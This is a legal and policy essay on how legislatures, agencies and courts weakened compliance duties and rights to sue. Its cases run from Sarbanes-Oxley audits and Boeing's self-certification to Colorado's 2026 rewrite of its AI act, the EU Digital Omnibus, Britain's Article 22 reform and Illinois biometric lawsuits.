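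Compliance costs are another possible explanation, besides regulatory capture. The SEC's *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026) cites a finding by Congress's audit office that these costs burden smaller companies more. It also notes that the number of companies reporting on domestic forms fell from 6,996 in 2004 to 5,976 in 2024. The SEC accepts that the auditor's check makes managers' reports more reliable and can expose weaknesses the managers missed. Georgiev replies that the evidence linking compliance costs to the decline is mixed, and that several good studies attribute it to weaker investor demand for small companies.

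Supporters of compliance duties count on auditors, who earn fees from the check, to defend those duties. In *ICFR's Role in the Public Company Accountability Framework*, the auditors' association, the Center for Audit Quality, stresses the value of strong controls. Auditors have not stopped the exemptions, but the duty has survived for 24 years at the biggest companies, which also pay the highest fees.

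### Boeing and the certification of its own aircraft

A duty can also weaken when the regulated company takes over the checking. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify an airliner's design before it can carry passengers in the United States. The FAA has long let some manufacturers' employees make technical findings on its behalf, partly because it lacks the staff and expertise to examine everything. In 2009 it gave Boeing a broader authorisation that let the company select and manage these employees itself.

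Two Boeing 737 MAXs crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, software called MCAS responded to false readings from a single sensor by repeatedly pushing the plane's nose down. The House transportation committee concluded in September 2020 that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the FAA, and that the FAA's delegation of authority to Boeing employees had created conflicts of interest. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey that the committee obtained, 39% of responding employees with delegated authority perceived undue pressure.

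The legal duty to obtain a certificate did not change during this period, but Congress encouraged more delegation in a law that Boeing had lobbied for and President Trump signed 24 days before the first crash. In December 2020 Congress partly reversed this policy with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve the individual employees who exercise delegated authority. Before it delegates findings on critical design features, it must review the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical systems, and supervisors who interfere with delegated employees face penalties.

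The FAA kept delegating some safety certification to Boeing. In 2019 it took back the final safety sign-off for each new 737 MAX, but in September 2025 it returned part of that job, with the agency and the company issuing certificates in alternate weeks. Oversight of Boeing therefore loosened while flying seemed safe, tightened after 346 deaths and then began to loosen again, rather than declining steadily.

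The victims' families could sue Boeing under ordinary liability law, and in 2021 the company accepted liability for the second crash. The prospect of such suits did not lead Boeing to fix the software before the first crash.

### How courts narrowed the right to sue

*Rights and Retrenchment* (Stephen Burbank and Sean Farhang, 2017) traces the campaign since the Reagan administration against private enforcement of US federal law, meaning lawsuits brought by private parties. Burbank and Farhang collected bills from 1973 to 2014 that would have made suing harder, for instance by limiting class actions or the legal fees that losing defendants must pay. Few became law. Opponents of private enforcement also tried to change the federal rules of court procedure, with modest results. They had the most success in the Supreme Court, where plaintiffs won a shrinking share of private enforcement cases.

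Burbank and Farhang's explanation is that few voters follow court rulings on procedure, whereas a legislator who votes to abolish people's right to sue over discrimination has to defend that vote. A court can leave the right in place and still change who may bring a case, what a plaintiff must prove at the outset, or whether many people may sue together. Judges may be sceptical of lawsuits without any lobbying, which qualifies the argument that rights are safer because judges are harder to lobby.

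Federal agencies had issued rules that barred recipients of federal money from using practices with discriminatory effects, even unintended ones. In 2001, the Supreme Court held in *Alexander v. Sandoval* that private people could not sue to enforce those rules. The ruling can affect claims about biased software. It left enforcement to the government, and in December 2025 the Justice Department repealed its own version of the rules.

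The Supreme Court selects its own cases, so part of the fall in plaintiffs' success may reflect a change in which disputes it hears. Congress can also override the Court, as it did in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which reversed several rulings that had weakened employment discrimination claims. The Act also let victims of intentional discrimination seek damages before a jury. Overriding the Court takes a majority in both chambers and usually the president's signature, while five justices can narrow a right.

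Congress did narrow one major right to sue, which lets investors bring a fraud claim when they believe a company lied about its finances. Technology and accounting firms complained that lawyers were filing weak cases to extract settlements, and in December 1995 Congress passed the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act over President Clinton's veto. An investor must now state, in the first filing, facts that strongly suggest the defendant acted dishonestly or recklessly, and generally cannot demand the company's documents until a judge has let the case proceed. A similar rule for AI would stop most rejected job applicants at the first step, since the employer and its vendor hold the evidence of how the software scored them.

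The Supreme Court ruled in 1994 that investors could not sue accountants and others who merely assisted a fraud. The 1995 Act gave the SEC power to pursue these helpers but did not restore the investors' right to sue them.

Even so, the number of federal securities suits soon recovered from a dip in 1996, although judges dismissed a larger share of them. Some lawyers sued in state courts instead, until Congress blocked most of those suits in 1998. The right to sue had defenders with money at stake, including pension funds with large losses and lawyers who take a share of any settlement. A job applicant who wants a person rather than an AI system to read her CV has no comparable sum to offer a lawyer.

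### Arbitration clauses

Companies can also use contracts to keep people out of court. An arbitration clause sends disputes to a private arbitrator, and many such clauses forbid group claims. Vincent and Liza Concepcion sued AT&T for charging them $30.22 in sales tax on phones advertised as free. California's courts refused to enforce most bans on group claims over small sums in consumer contracts, because they reasoned that few people would pursue such a claim alone. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that a 1925 federal arbitration law overrode California's rule. In 2018 the Court extended this approach to employees' group claims.

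Arbitration clauses are common in employment. In 2018 the labour scholar Alexander Colvin estimated, from a survey for the Economic Policy Institute, that they covered 56% of non-union private-sector employees, about 60 million people. Employers can also use them with job applicants. The clause in *Circuit City v. Adams*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2001, was in a job application form. If a state gave rejected applicants a right to sue over automated decisions, an employer could therefore send many of the claims to arbitration by having applicants accept such a clause when they apply.

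People bound by arbitration clauses can still bring the same claims, but few do. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, reported in 2015 that there were roughly 600 arbitration filings a year in the consumer finance markets it studied. Class settlements over consumer finance made about 32 million people a year eligible for relief. In 2017 the Bureau banned clauses that blocked group claims. Congress cancelled the ban within months, after the vice-president broke a tie in the Senate.

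Claimants have found some ways around arbitration clauses. Lawyers filed more than 75,000 individual arbitration demands against Amazon, mostly over recordings by its Alexa devices. Amazon, which had agreed to pay the filing fees, dropped its arbitration requirement in 2021. In 2022 Congress let people who allege sexual harassment or assault avoid arbitration clauses they had signed before the dispute.

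Arbitration clauses do not bind regulators. In 2002, the Supreme Court held that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission could sue Waffle House and seek compensation for a worker who had agreed to arbitrate. An agency that chooses to act can therefore go to court even when an arbitration clause prevents the worker from doing so.

### The EU's cuts to sustainability rules

EU legislators recently weakened duties and private claims in one package. The EU's 2022 reporting directive required companies to publish information on their environmental and social effects and have it checked by an outside party. Its 2024 due diligence directive required the largest companies to look for and address human rights abuses and environmental damage in their supply chains. People harmed by a company's failure to do so could claim compensation under EU-wide rules.

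In February 2025 the European Commission proposed cutting back both directives, citing competitiveness. Legislators first passed a "stop-the-clock" directive that postponed several requirements, as described in A&O Shearman's *Omnibus I Directive Published In OJ* (2026). They agreed on the substantive changes in December 2025, and the amending directive entered into force on 18 March 2026.

The EU cut the scope of its due diligence law by 70%, leaving 2,907 companies, and the scope of its reporting law by 90%, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *CSDDD Omnibus*. Companies still covered by the due diligence law no longer have to adopt climate transition plans and have until July 2029 to comply. Sustainability reports will still need only "limited" assurance from an outside assurer, according to Mondaq's *Omnibus I Directive Published*. This means the assurer states only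 that nothing it saw suggested a serious error. The EU dropped the planned move to "reasonable" assurance, which resembles a full financial audit.

The right to sue fared worse than the duty it enforced. Legislators removed the EU-wide liability rules for every company, leaving liability to national law. They also deleted a requirement to review how well the rules on liability and penalties work, according to Clifford Chance's *Omnibus I* (2026). The reform ended a guarantee that courts would apply the EU country's liability rules when the harm happened abroad, according to Reed Smith's *EU approves Omnibus I*. A worker injured at a supplier in Bangladesh may therefore have to rely on Bangladeshi law even in a German court. Some victims can still sue in France, which has had its own liability rule for supply chains since 2017.

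No company had been required to comply with the due diligence law yet, so few of its defenders had already spent money on compliance. Large listed companies had begun publishing the sustainability reports required by the reporting law, yet that law lost a larger share of the companies it covered than the due diligence law did. Most of the companies it no longer covered had not started reporting.

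### How far these records apply to AI

In the American cases, the main sentence of the obligation mostly survived, but a less conspicuous rule changed. The SEC altered the definition of a filer, the FAA changed who did the checking, and the Supreme Court changed who could sue together. An AI law is likely to be vulnerable in the same places, especially if it lets an agency set thresholds or allows contracts to specify where disputes are heard. Compliance duties were weakened mainly by legislatures and agencies, and rights to sue mainly by courts, although Illinois legislators later narrowed a right to sue over biometric data.

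These cases are not a fair sample, because scholars and journalists write about Boeing and section 404(b) precisely because people fought over them. The yearly audit of public companies' financial statements has attracted far less attention and has lasted since the 1930s. Investors read the accounts and lenders ask for them, so companies would buy many of these audits even without a legal duty. Hardly anyone outside a company has a comparable use for a bias audit, so section 404(b) is a better comparison for bias audits than the financial statement audit is.

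Financial auditors had decades of accounting practice to draw on when Congress created section 404(b) of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. AI auditors agree much less on what to measure, so companies have more room to choose an easy test. The American rights to sue in this comparison mostly concern money or discrimination, and a successful plaintiff can receive damages large enough to interest a lawyer. A right to an explanation or to human review may lead only to a letter or a second look at the decision, so the narrowing of class actions would badly weaken it.

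The Boeing case may also make failed oversight look easier to fix than it would be in AI. Investigators recovered the flight recorders, traced both crashes to the same software and gave Congress a clear fault to correct. Nobody carries out a comparable investigation when hiring software wrongly rejects thousands of people. A severe accident with a frontier model might prompt a similar inquiry, but a legislature that waited for one would act only after the harm had occurred.

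## Colorado and the European Union, where lawmakers revised both kinds at once

Congress, the SEC and the Supreme Court weakened audit duties and rights to sue in different decades and for different reasons, so it is hard to tell whether the form of the obligation mattered. Colorado and the European Union offer a closer comparison because in each place the same lawmakers reopened individual rights and compliance duties at about the same time, while companies complained about the cost of both. Colorado passed a replacement law in May 2026. The EU finished revising its AI duties in June 2026 and is still negotiating over its data rights.

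### How Colorado's first act came undone

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) made Colorado the first US state to regulate broadly how private companies use AI to make decisions. It covers high-risk systems, meaning software that makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision" about someone's job, loan, home, insurance, health care or similar. It mainly addresses "algorithmic discrimination", in which software unlawfully disadvantages people because of their race, sex, age or another protected trait. Governor Jared Polis signed the act in May 2024 but, according to the National Law Review, urged legislators to "significantly improve" it before it was due to take effect on 1 February 2026.

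An attempt to amend the act failed in the spring of 2025. In a special session that August, legislators moved the start date to 30 June 2026 and left the rest largely intact, according to an update to Werner's *Colorado Governor Signs Landmark AI Consumer Protection Bill into Law* (2024). In April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued in federal court to block the act, arguing mainly that it violated freedom of speech. The US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side, and Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, agreed not to enforce the act for the time being.

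The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the official record of the replacement bill, shows that senators introduced it on 1 May. The Senate first passed it by 34 votes to 1 and the House by 57 to 6, and Polis signed it on 14 May. Senator Robert Rodriguez led both the 2024 act and the bill that repealed it. The lawsuit may have sped up the repeal, but it can't be the only reason for it, because legislators had been trying to revise the act for a year before xAI sued.

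The replacement and most of the repeal take effect on 1 January 2027. On a literal reading, the 2024 act therefore began to apply on 30 June 2026 and will remain law for six months. Only the attorney general can enforce it, so Weiser's undertaking left it without effect.

### What the replacement dropped, kept and weakened

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) replaces the entire 2024 text. The table compares their main provisions. A developer makes the software, and a deployer, such as an employer, uses it to make decisions.

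| Provision | 2024 act | 2026 act | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty of care | Developers and deployers must use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination | None | Dropped |
| Risk programme | Deployers must run a documented programme to find and reduce discrimination | None | Dropped |
| Impact assessment | Deployers must complete one every year and within 90 days of a substantial change | None | Dropped |
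| Reports of discrimination | Companies must tell the attorney general within 90 days if they discover it | None | Dropped |
| Developer's documents | Uses, limits, training data, and how the developer tested for bias and reduced it | Uses, limits, training data, instructions and notice of updates | Weakened |
| Notice | Before the decision, directly to the person where possible | Before the decision, but a prominent public notice or link is enough | Weakened |
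| Explanation | The principal reasons for the decision and the software's part in it | The decision and the software's part in it, within 30 days | Weakened, with a deadline added |
| Correction | Any incorrect personal data the system processed | Inaccurate data, but not opinions, predictions or scores | Narrowed |
| Human review | On appeal, "if technically feasible" | On request, "to the extent commercially reasonable" | Weakened, with a definition added |
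| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, usually after 60 days' warning until 2030 | Weakened |
| Private right of action | None | None | Unchanged |

The 2024 act already included notice, explanation, correction and human review, in a section about the deployer's duty to avoid algorithmic discrimination. The 2026 act moves correction and human review to a section headed "Consumer rights". Legislators deleted most of the duties and edited rights that people were already due to receive, though the new heading makes it look as if Colorado replaced duties with rights.

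Most of the edits reduce what people are entitled to. The 2024 act entitled a rejected applicant to the principal reasons for the decision. The 2026 act instead entitles her to a plain-language description of the decision and the software's role. An employer could therefore tell her that software ranked her application and that applicants below a certain rank were rejected, without telling her why she ranked low. She can also ask for the name of the software and the types and sources of personal data it used, but these don't give the reason for her rejection either.

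The new condition on human review matters more, because it makes the right easier to refuse. The old condition, "technically feasible", would have excused few employers, since a person can nearly always read a CV. The new one, "commercially reasonable", lets an employer argue that reading it again would cost too much. But the 2026 act also makes the right harder to satisfy with a token review by defining a meaningful one, which the 2024 act did not. The reviewer must be trained, have the power to change the decision, consider the relevant primary evidence and not default to the software's output. Having a recruiter approve each rejection in a few seconds would not meet that definition.

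The definitions have changed too. Under the 2024 act, software was a substantial factor if it assisted in a decision and could alter the outcome. Under the 2026 act, its output must actually affect the outcome and be more than a trivial factor. Decisions about legal services are no longer covered, and most health-care providers are exempt except when they hire staff. These changes narrow every right and duty in the act. A few other edits broaden the act. It now protects people from outside Colorado whom a company evaluates for an opportunity there, and a developer can no longer use a contract to make its customer pay for the developer's own part in a discrimination claim.

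Some compliance duties survived. Developers must still document their software, deployers must post notices, and both must keep records for three years. These procedures help individuals find out about a decision and question it. Legislators removed the procedures for finding patterns across many decisions, so the 2026 act does not require anyone to look for them. The 2024 act would have required employers to do so every year.

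### What a rejected applicant could do in 2027

Suppose an employer in Denver uses software to reject an applicant in March 2027. The application page may have included a link saying that the employer uses such software. Within 30 days, the employer must describe the software's role and tell her how to ask for a review. If the employer ignores her request, she cannot sue under the act, but she can report the employer to the attorney general. If the breach can be fixed, the attorney general must normally notify the employer and wait 60 days before acting. An employer that reviews her application in that time will normally pay nothing. An employer that breaks the act knowingly or repeatedly can lose the 60 days.

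She can still sue under Colorado's ordinary discrimination law, which the act leaves in place, but she will have no impact assessment to use as evidence. The 2024 act let the attorney general demand assessments but exempted them from public records requests, so she could have obtained one only if a court had ordered the employer to produce its copy.

For the 2026–27 budget year, legislators gave the state's law department $46,190 for the act, assuming it would need an additional 0.4 of a full-time employee. That money has to cover both rulemaking and enforcement. Starting in January 2028, the attorney general must report each year how many cases the office has brought and how many companies received time to fix a violation. But this requirement expires on 1 January 2030, so there will be only two reports unless legislators renew it.

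### The rules the attorney general has yet to settle

The act requires the attorney general to adopt rules by 1 January 2027 on what companies must disclose after a decision, and on correction and human review. The attorney general may also issue rules on when software "materially influences" a decision. The process must include consumer advocates, developers and deployers, with written comments and at least one public hearing. How well the rights protect people will depend largely on these rules, especially on how they treat "commercially reasonable". The SEC narrowed the auditor's check by redefining a category of company, and Colorado's attorney general could similarly widen or narrow the right to human review.

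During the rulemaking in autumn 2026, the Chamber of Commerce asked for twelve more months. The attorney general cannot change a date set in the statute, though the office could again hold back from enforcing it. If legislators postponed the act by a year, the rights would start on 1 January 2028, 23 months after the date in the 2024 act. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and Weiser's last term ends in January 2027, so his successor will decide how vigorously to enforce it. As of early December 2026, no company in Colorado has had to answer to the state under either act for a missing impact assessment or a refused human review.

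### The EU postponed its duties

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus. One half of the package would amend the AI Act, and the other would amend the GDPR and several other data laws.

The AI half passed in just over seven months. The Council of the EU's *Draft Minutes* (2026) record that the member states adopted it on 29 June, after the European Parliament had approved the same text. The minutes list no countries as voting against the AI law or abstaining, as they do for two other laws adopted that day, although Belgium and Greece attached statements. The law delayed the duties for systems such as hiring software to December 2027, and those for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, such as machinery, to August 2028.

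The Commission's main argument for delay was that the standards committee had not finished the technical standards that would detail companies' duties. The Commission first proposed to start the duties once standards and other support were available, and no later than the two new dates. Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates, which make further delay harder because it would require another law. Industry's large share of the committee's seats does not show that anyone slowed the work on purpose. But opponents of a duty that relies on unfinished standards have a respectable reason to postpone it, which opponents of a right to human review do not.

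The EU's high-risk duties have survived better than Colorado's so far. Legislators mostly changed their start date, and most of the obligations on providers and employers remain in the AI Act. However, Colorado's repeal came nine months after its delay, and the EU made deep cuts to its sustainability rules within a year of a "stop-the-clock" law. New York postponed its audit law and then let it take effect. The delay to the high-risk duties is a reason for concern, but three cases are too few to predict what will happen to them.

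### Whether the right to an explanation moved with the duties

The Commission's proposal postponed three sections of the AI Act's chapter on high-risk systems. The right to an explanation in Article 86 is in the chapter on enforcement and remedies, so under the proposal's wording it has applied since 2 August 2026, sixteen months before the postponed duties begin to apply.

The right to an explanation keeps its start date, but it may be of little use until December 2027 because legislators postponed the duties that support it. They also postponed the rule that determines which systems count as high-risk, so an employer could argue that it has no high-risk system to explain before that date. A court might reject this argument, because Article 86 refers to a list of uses in an annex that names hiring software. But the postponed duties include the provider's duty to tell the employer how the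 system works and the employer's duty to tell applicants that it uses such a system. Few applicants will ask for an explanation without that notice, and an employer without the provider's information may have little to tell them.

### The attempt to rewrite Article 22

The data half included the Commission's rewrite of Article 22 of the GDPR. The article currently gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to solely automated decisions. The rewrite would instead have allowed companies to make such decisions if one of three conditions held. Those conditions resemble today's exceptions, but the new wording would have ended the argument for reading Article 22 as a prohibition.

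The proposal also changed the exception for decisions that are necessary for a contract. Regulators have read "necessary" strictly, so a company cannot use the exception if it has a workable, less intrusive alternative, such as a human decision. Under the Commission's wording, the exception would have applied even if a human could have made the decision. An employer with 300 applications, which two recruiters could read in a week, would have had a much better case for letting software reject applicants.

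According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the member states, which negotiate in the Council, appeared to have dropped the changes from an early compromise text. EDRi credited criticism from civil society, academics and data protection authorities, among others. EDRi campaigned against the rewrite, so it has reason to emphasise the effect of that criticism, but it had no evident reason to report a change that hadn't been made. Its assessment dates from March 2026, and governments continued to revise the text until October, so it is good evidence of the direction they took but weaker evidence of the final wording.

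The governments' ambassadors failed to agree on 7 October but succeeded on 21 October, as Rijo (2026) reports in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*. The agreed text, document 14756/26, is a 179-page negotiating position, not a law. Parliament must adopt its own position before talks can begin, and its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments. The privacy organisation noyb considered 248 of the amendments from the centre-right EPP, the largest group, harmful to privacy. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, found that the camps in Parliament were still far from agreement in early October. Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and any line can change until the final deal, as Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Daten-Omnibus*. The current Article 22 remains in force in the meantime.

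### How the data half still weakens rights

If an employer doesn't tell an applicant that software rejected her, her best way to find out is another GDPR right, Article 15, which lets her demand a copy of her data and information about any automated decision. The Commission proposed to let companies refuse such a request, or charge for it, if the person abuses the right for purposes other than protecting her data. Companies could raise that objection against an applicant who wants evidence for a discrimination claim. Limits on access requests outlasted the rewrite of Article 22 in the negotiations, and they could weaken Article 22 even if its text stays the same.

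The effect may be greatest at work. Uber drivers have used access requests to defend their labour rights, according to Turki (2026) in *Digitaler Omnibus*. The same article describes a study by the European Trade Union Institute (ETUI), a research body linked to Europe's trade unions, which concludes that the Commission's proposal would weaken employees' data rights. ETUI studied the proposal, not the text governments later agreed on, and its unions want to keep access requests as a tool in disputes. Companies would reply that access requests under the GDPR were never meant for such disputes. They disagree about whether the right to see one's data exists only to protect the data, or also to let people check how an employer treats them.

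Governments also agreed on a new Article 88bis, which would let companies use personal data to develop and run AI on the basis of a "legitimate interest", without consent. noyb's *AI* (2026) calls this "digital expropriation". The group, founded by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, objects that the article would cover people who were never customers of an AI company, and data they entered decades ago. The Council's text refers to the right to object and to companies' general duty to organise their compliance, but noyb points out that both already apply, so the reference adds no protection.

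Cornelißen describes a smaller change. AI companies often rely on legitimate interest today, though this is legally contested, and the new article would write the practice into law. The two accounts differ over what would remain of the GDPR's current balancing test, under which a company cannot rely on its legitimate interest if the person's interests outweigh it. noyb expects the new article to decide the test in the company's favour in nearly every case. If the article only names AI as one possible legitimate interest, regulators and courts could still rule against a particular use. noyb's prediction is plausible because a company would cite the article in every dispute, but the outcome would depend on judges.

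Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the whole position. noyb lists Germany as a supporter of the AI article. Both can be right, since Germany's known objections concerned other matters, such as cookie rules and the lack of a prior study of the package's effects.

The Commission also proposed an exception that would let developers keep processing sensitive data about health, religion or ethnic origin that remains in their training material, if they try to avoid collecting it and remove what they find. In the AI half, it proposed letting more companies process sensitive data to detect bias. An auditor can't compare how software treats ethnic groups without knowing who belongs to which group, so a serious audit duty requires some exception to a data right.

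Member governments rejected one of the Commission's largest changes, a narrower definition of personal data. White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, reports that they kept the present definition and added standards for pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names. Since GDPR rights apply only to personal data, a narrower definition would have cut back all of them. The governments instead want the European Data Protection Board, the joint body of national regulators, to issue an opinion on when pseudonymised data stops others from identifying a person. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), which favours lighter rules, objects that the Council's drafts give more power to regulators who already interpret the GDPR too strictly. Supporters of the rights may welcome that for now, but a later Board could interpret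 the rules more loosely.

Governments also added a requirement that the Commission report on whether GDPR obligations are proportionate for small companies. Such a report could lead to an exemption, judging by the history of the auditor's check, from which Congress eventually exempted small companies permanently.

### Whether the EU Charter or the age of the rule explains the difference

Lawmakers in both Colorado and the European Union kept more of the text of the rights than of the duties. Differences between the two cases help distinguish among several competing explanations.

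The EU's Court of Justice can annul a law that violates the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, as it did in 2014 with a directive that made telecoms companies store customers' data. Legislators who weaken data protection therefore take a legal risk that they don't take when they postpone a risk assessment. But Article 8 of the Charter names the rights to access and correct one's data and doesn't mention automated decisions, yet access requests proved less safe than Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers automated decisions. The Charter probably helped to protect the GDPR as a whole, but it doesn't explain which GDPR rights governments defended, or what happened in Colorado, where the rights in the 2024 act were ordinary statute law.

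Article 22 is much older than the high-risk duties. The EU's 1995 data protection directive contained a similar rule, so companies have been subject to one for about three decades, while the high-risk duties had not started when legislators postponed them. This fits the finding that laws face the greatest danger in their first decade. The GDPR's compliance duties are as old as its version of Article 22, so they offer a partial check on whether age explains the difference. The Commission proposed to keep the impact assessment in Article 35 and standardise it with common lists and a template. It proposed heavier changes to the duty to report data breaches to regulators, limiting it to breaches that pose a high risk and extending the deadline from 72 to 96 hours. The proposals thus changed these older duties less than the new ones, which supports the explanation from age, though the older duties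 were not left intact.

Colorado's legislators repealed the main duties in the 2024 act but kept the rights. Age can't explain the difference, because the rights and duties came from the same vote, had the same start date and relied on the same enforcer. The threat of private lawsuits can't explain it either, because neither act allowed them, though that threat may still protect rights elsewhere.

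### Whether the rights survived because they cost less

An impact assessment costs money for each system every year, whether or not anyone complains. A right to human review costs money only when someone uses it. Let *A* be the yearly cost of the assessment, *N* the number of people the company turns down, *r* the share of them who ask for a review, and *c* the cost of one review. The right is cheaper than the duty as long as

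*N* × *r* × *c* < *A*, or *r* < *A* / (*N* × *c*).

Suppose an assessment costs $20,000, the company rejects 10,000 applicants a year, and each review costs $20. The right is then cheaper if fewer than 10% of the rejected applicants ask for a review. The reviews would cost $2,000 if 1% ask and $60,000 if 30% ask.

| Share who ask for a review | Yearly cost of reviews | Yearly cost of the assessment |
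|---|---|---|
| 1% | $2,000 | $20,000 |
| 10% | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| 30% | $60,000 | $20,000 |

A company that expects few requests would rather accept the right than the duty. Colorado's new condition also protects the company if requests exceed its forecast. If 30% of people asked for review, it could argue that reviewing them all is no longer commercially reasonable. The calculation leaves out the cost of notices, which the company must provide either way, and of a penalty, which the 60-day warning makes unlikely.

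Cost was also the stated reason for reform in Europe. The Council of the EU's *EU Council Omnibus Third Compromise text May 27 2026* (2026) lists cutting administrative compliance costs for businesses as an aim in one recital and commits to preserving "the same level of data protection" in another. Legislators who want to do both have a reason to cut paperwork before rights.

Rights may survive because they bind less than compliance duties do. Colorado supports this explanation, since the rights that remain there apply only on request, can be overridden for commercial reasons and leave the person no recourse except the attorney general. The EU supports it too, since people there do use their right to make access requests, and the Commission proposed to limit it.

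Article 22 fits less well, because the Commission had little reason to loosen a rule that constrained nobody. The rule has also lately applied more widely than its wording suggests. In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice applied it to credit scores that lenders rely on heavily, and Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, links it to an €825 million fine on Uber. Governments nevertheless moved to restore the right after its supporters objected. So a right that does bind can survive, at least where organised groups defend it and it has a long history.

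Colorado's repealed duties differed from the surviving rights in subject as well as form, which further complicates the comparison. The duty of care, the risk programme, the impact assessment and the reports to the attorney general all concerned algorithmic discrimination, a term that the 2026 act no longer uses. Federal officials objected to that subject, and the Justice Department had joined a lawsuit over it. Cost and subject were both reasons to delete the same provisions, so the Colorado case does not show which mattered more. A right to a second look does not oblige an employer to find out whether its software discriminates, and it gave xAI and the Justice Department much less to attack.

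## Rights that legislatures narrowed in Britain, Illinois and California

In Colorado and the EU, lawmakers kept more of the text of the rights than of the duties. The rights did worse in Britain, Illinois and California. Britain's Parliament rewrote its version of the GDPR's Article 22, which EU governments moved to protect. Illinois legislators cut the damages under a privacy law that had cost companies more than a billion dollars in settlements. California's privacy agency narrowed new rights over automated decisions before anyone could use them.

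### Britain turned a prohibition into a permission

Britain kept the GDPR, including Article 22, as domestic law after it left the EU. Freshfields' *UK data reforms unpacked* describes Article 22 as largely prohibiting significant decisions that software makes without meaningful human involvement. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* reports that the new articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions.

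Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". Article 22B still prohibits such decisions when they use sensitive data, with exceptions such as explicit consent. Article 22C sets safeguards for every significant automated decision, including those allowed under these exceptions. The company must tell the person about the decision and let her give her views, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Article 22D lets ministers add safeguards and specify by regulation what counts as meaningful human involvement.

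Before February 2026, an employer needed one of Article 22's three exceptions to reject a job applicant whose CV no recruiter had opened. It can now rely on its own legitimate interest in hiring efficiently, as long as the software uses no sensitive data. The applicant can still demand every safeguard listed in Article 22C.

The difference matters most for people who never object. Suppose an employer's software rejects 10,000 applicants, none of the old exceptions applies, and 100 applicants ask for a person to review the decision. Under the old article, the employer broke the law 10,000 times. Under the new one, it complies if it informs all the applicants and handles the 100 requests properly. Parliament removed the part of Article 22 that worked like a duty on companies and kept the part that individuals have to invoke.

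The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, describes the change as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*. It published draft guidance on 31 March 2026, and its consultation closed on 29 May, according to Freeths' *ICO consults on updated automated decision making and profiling guidance* (2026). The draft, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), covers which decisions fall under the new articles, when companies face restrictions and which safeguards they must provide. According to Wiggin's *Automated Decision-Making*, the guidance's length suggests that companies still have many requirements to meet.

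The British reforms also strengthened some protections. The phrase "no meaningful human involvement" makes it harder for an employer to escape the rules by having a recruiter click "approve" on every rejection. But ministers can change the meaning of "meaningful" without a new act, and Kennedys' *The UK DUA Act’s Reform Pillars* advises companies to watch that power. Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect* (2026) notes a statutory complaints regime that began on 19 June 2026. People can complain directly to a company, which must acknowledge the complaint within 30 days.

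No wave of expensive lawsuits preceded the reform. The government wanted a "more permissive framework", and the trade association techUK supported the change. Chambers' *What did the UK mean by smart data use* observes that businesses had lobbied on automated decisions for some time, often without realising that the old law allowed such decisions in some circumstances with human oversight. Companies may therefore have resented a rule that was less strict than they thought.

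Britain also helps explain why Article 22 has survived in the EU. British law had contained a rule on automated decisions since the Data Protection Act 1998, so the right's age did not protect it. However, the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights no longer applies in British law, and British courts cannot strike down an act of Parliament for violating it. This favours the Charter over age as an explanation, although one country is weak evidence. Britain did have a reason to keep the safeguards, because companies can send personal data freely from the EU to Britain only while the European Commission considers British protection essentially equivalent to the EU's.

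### How an unused Illinois law became expensive

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 covers fingerprints, voiceprints and scans of the eye, hand or face. Before a private company collects any of these, it must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get a written release. It must also publish a policy for deleting the data. These are compliance duties, but the release requirement also lets each person refuse. The act gives people a private right of action. A successful plaintiff can recover $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or actual losses if they are higher, plus legal fees.

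For years hardly anyone used it. Duane Morris' *Privacy Class Actions Continue To Proliferate As Plaintiffs Search For Winning Theories* puts the number of suits at about two a year from 2008 to 2016. The later counts below also come from Duane Morris, a law firm that defends companies. Some were reported by the court news site Legal Newsline, and the rest are from the firm's *The Landscape Of Privacy Class Actions Continued To Shift* (2026).

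| Year | Lawsuits filed | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2016 | About 2 a year | |
| 2017 | 57 | |
| 2019 | 321 | Illinois Supreme Court rules that plaintiffs need not show harm |
| 2022 | 362 | First jury verdict |
| 2023 | 417 | The same court allows a claim for every scan |
| 2024 | 427 | Legislature limits damages, from August |
| 2025 | 150 | First full year under the limit |

In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019), an amusement park had taken a 14-year-old boy's thumbprint for a season pass. His mother sued, and the park replied that he had suffered no harm. The Illinois Supreme Court held that the violation itself was enough, so a person can sue as soon as a company skips the consent form, even if nobody ever misuses the data.

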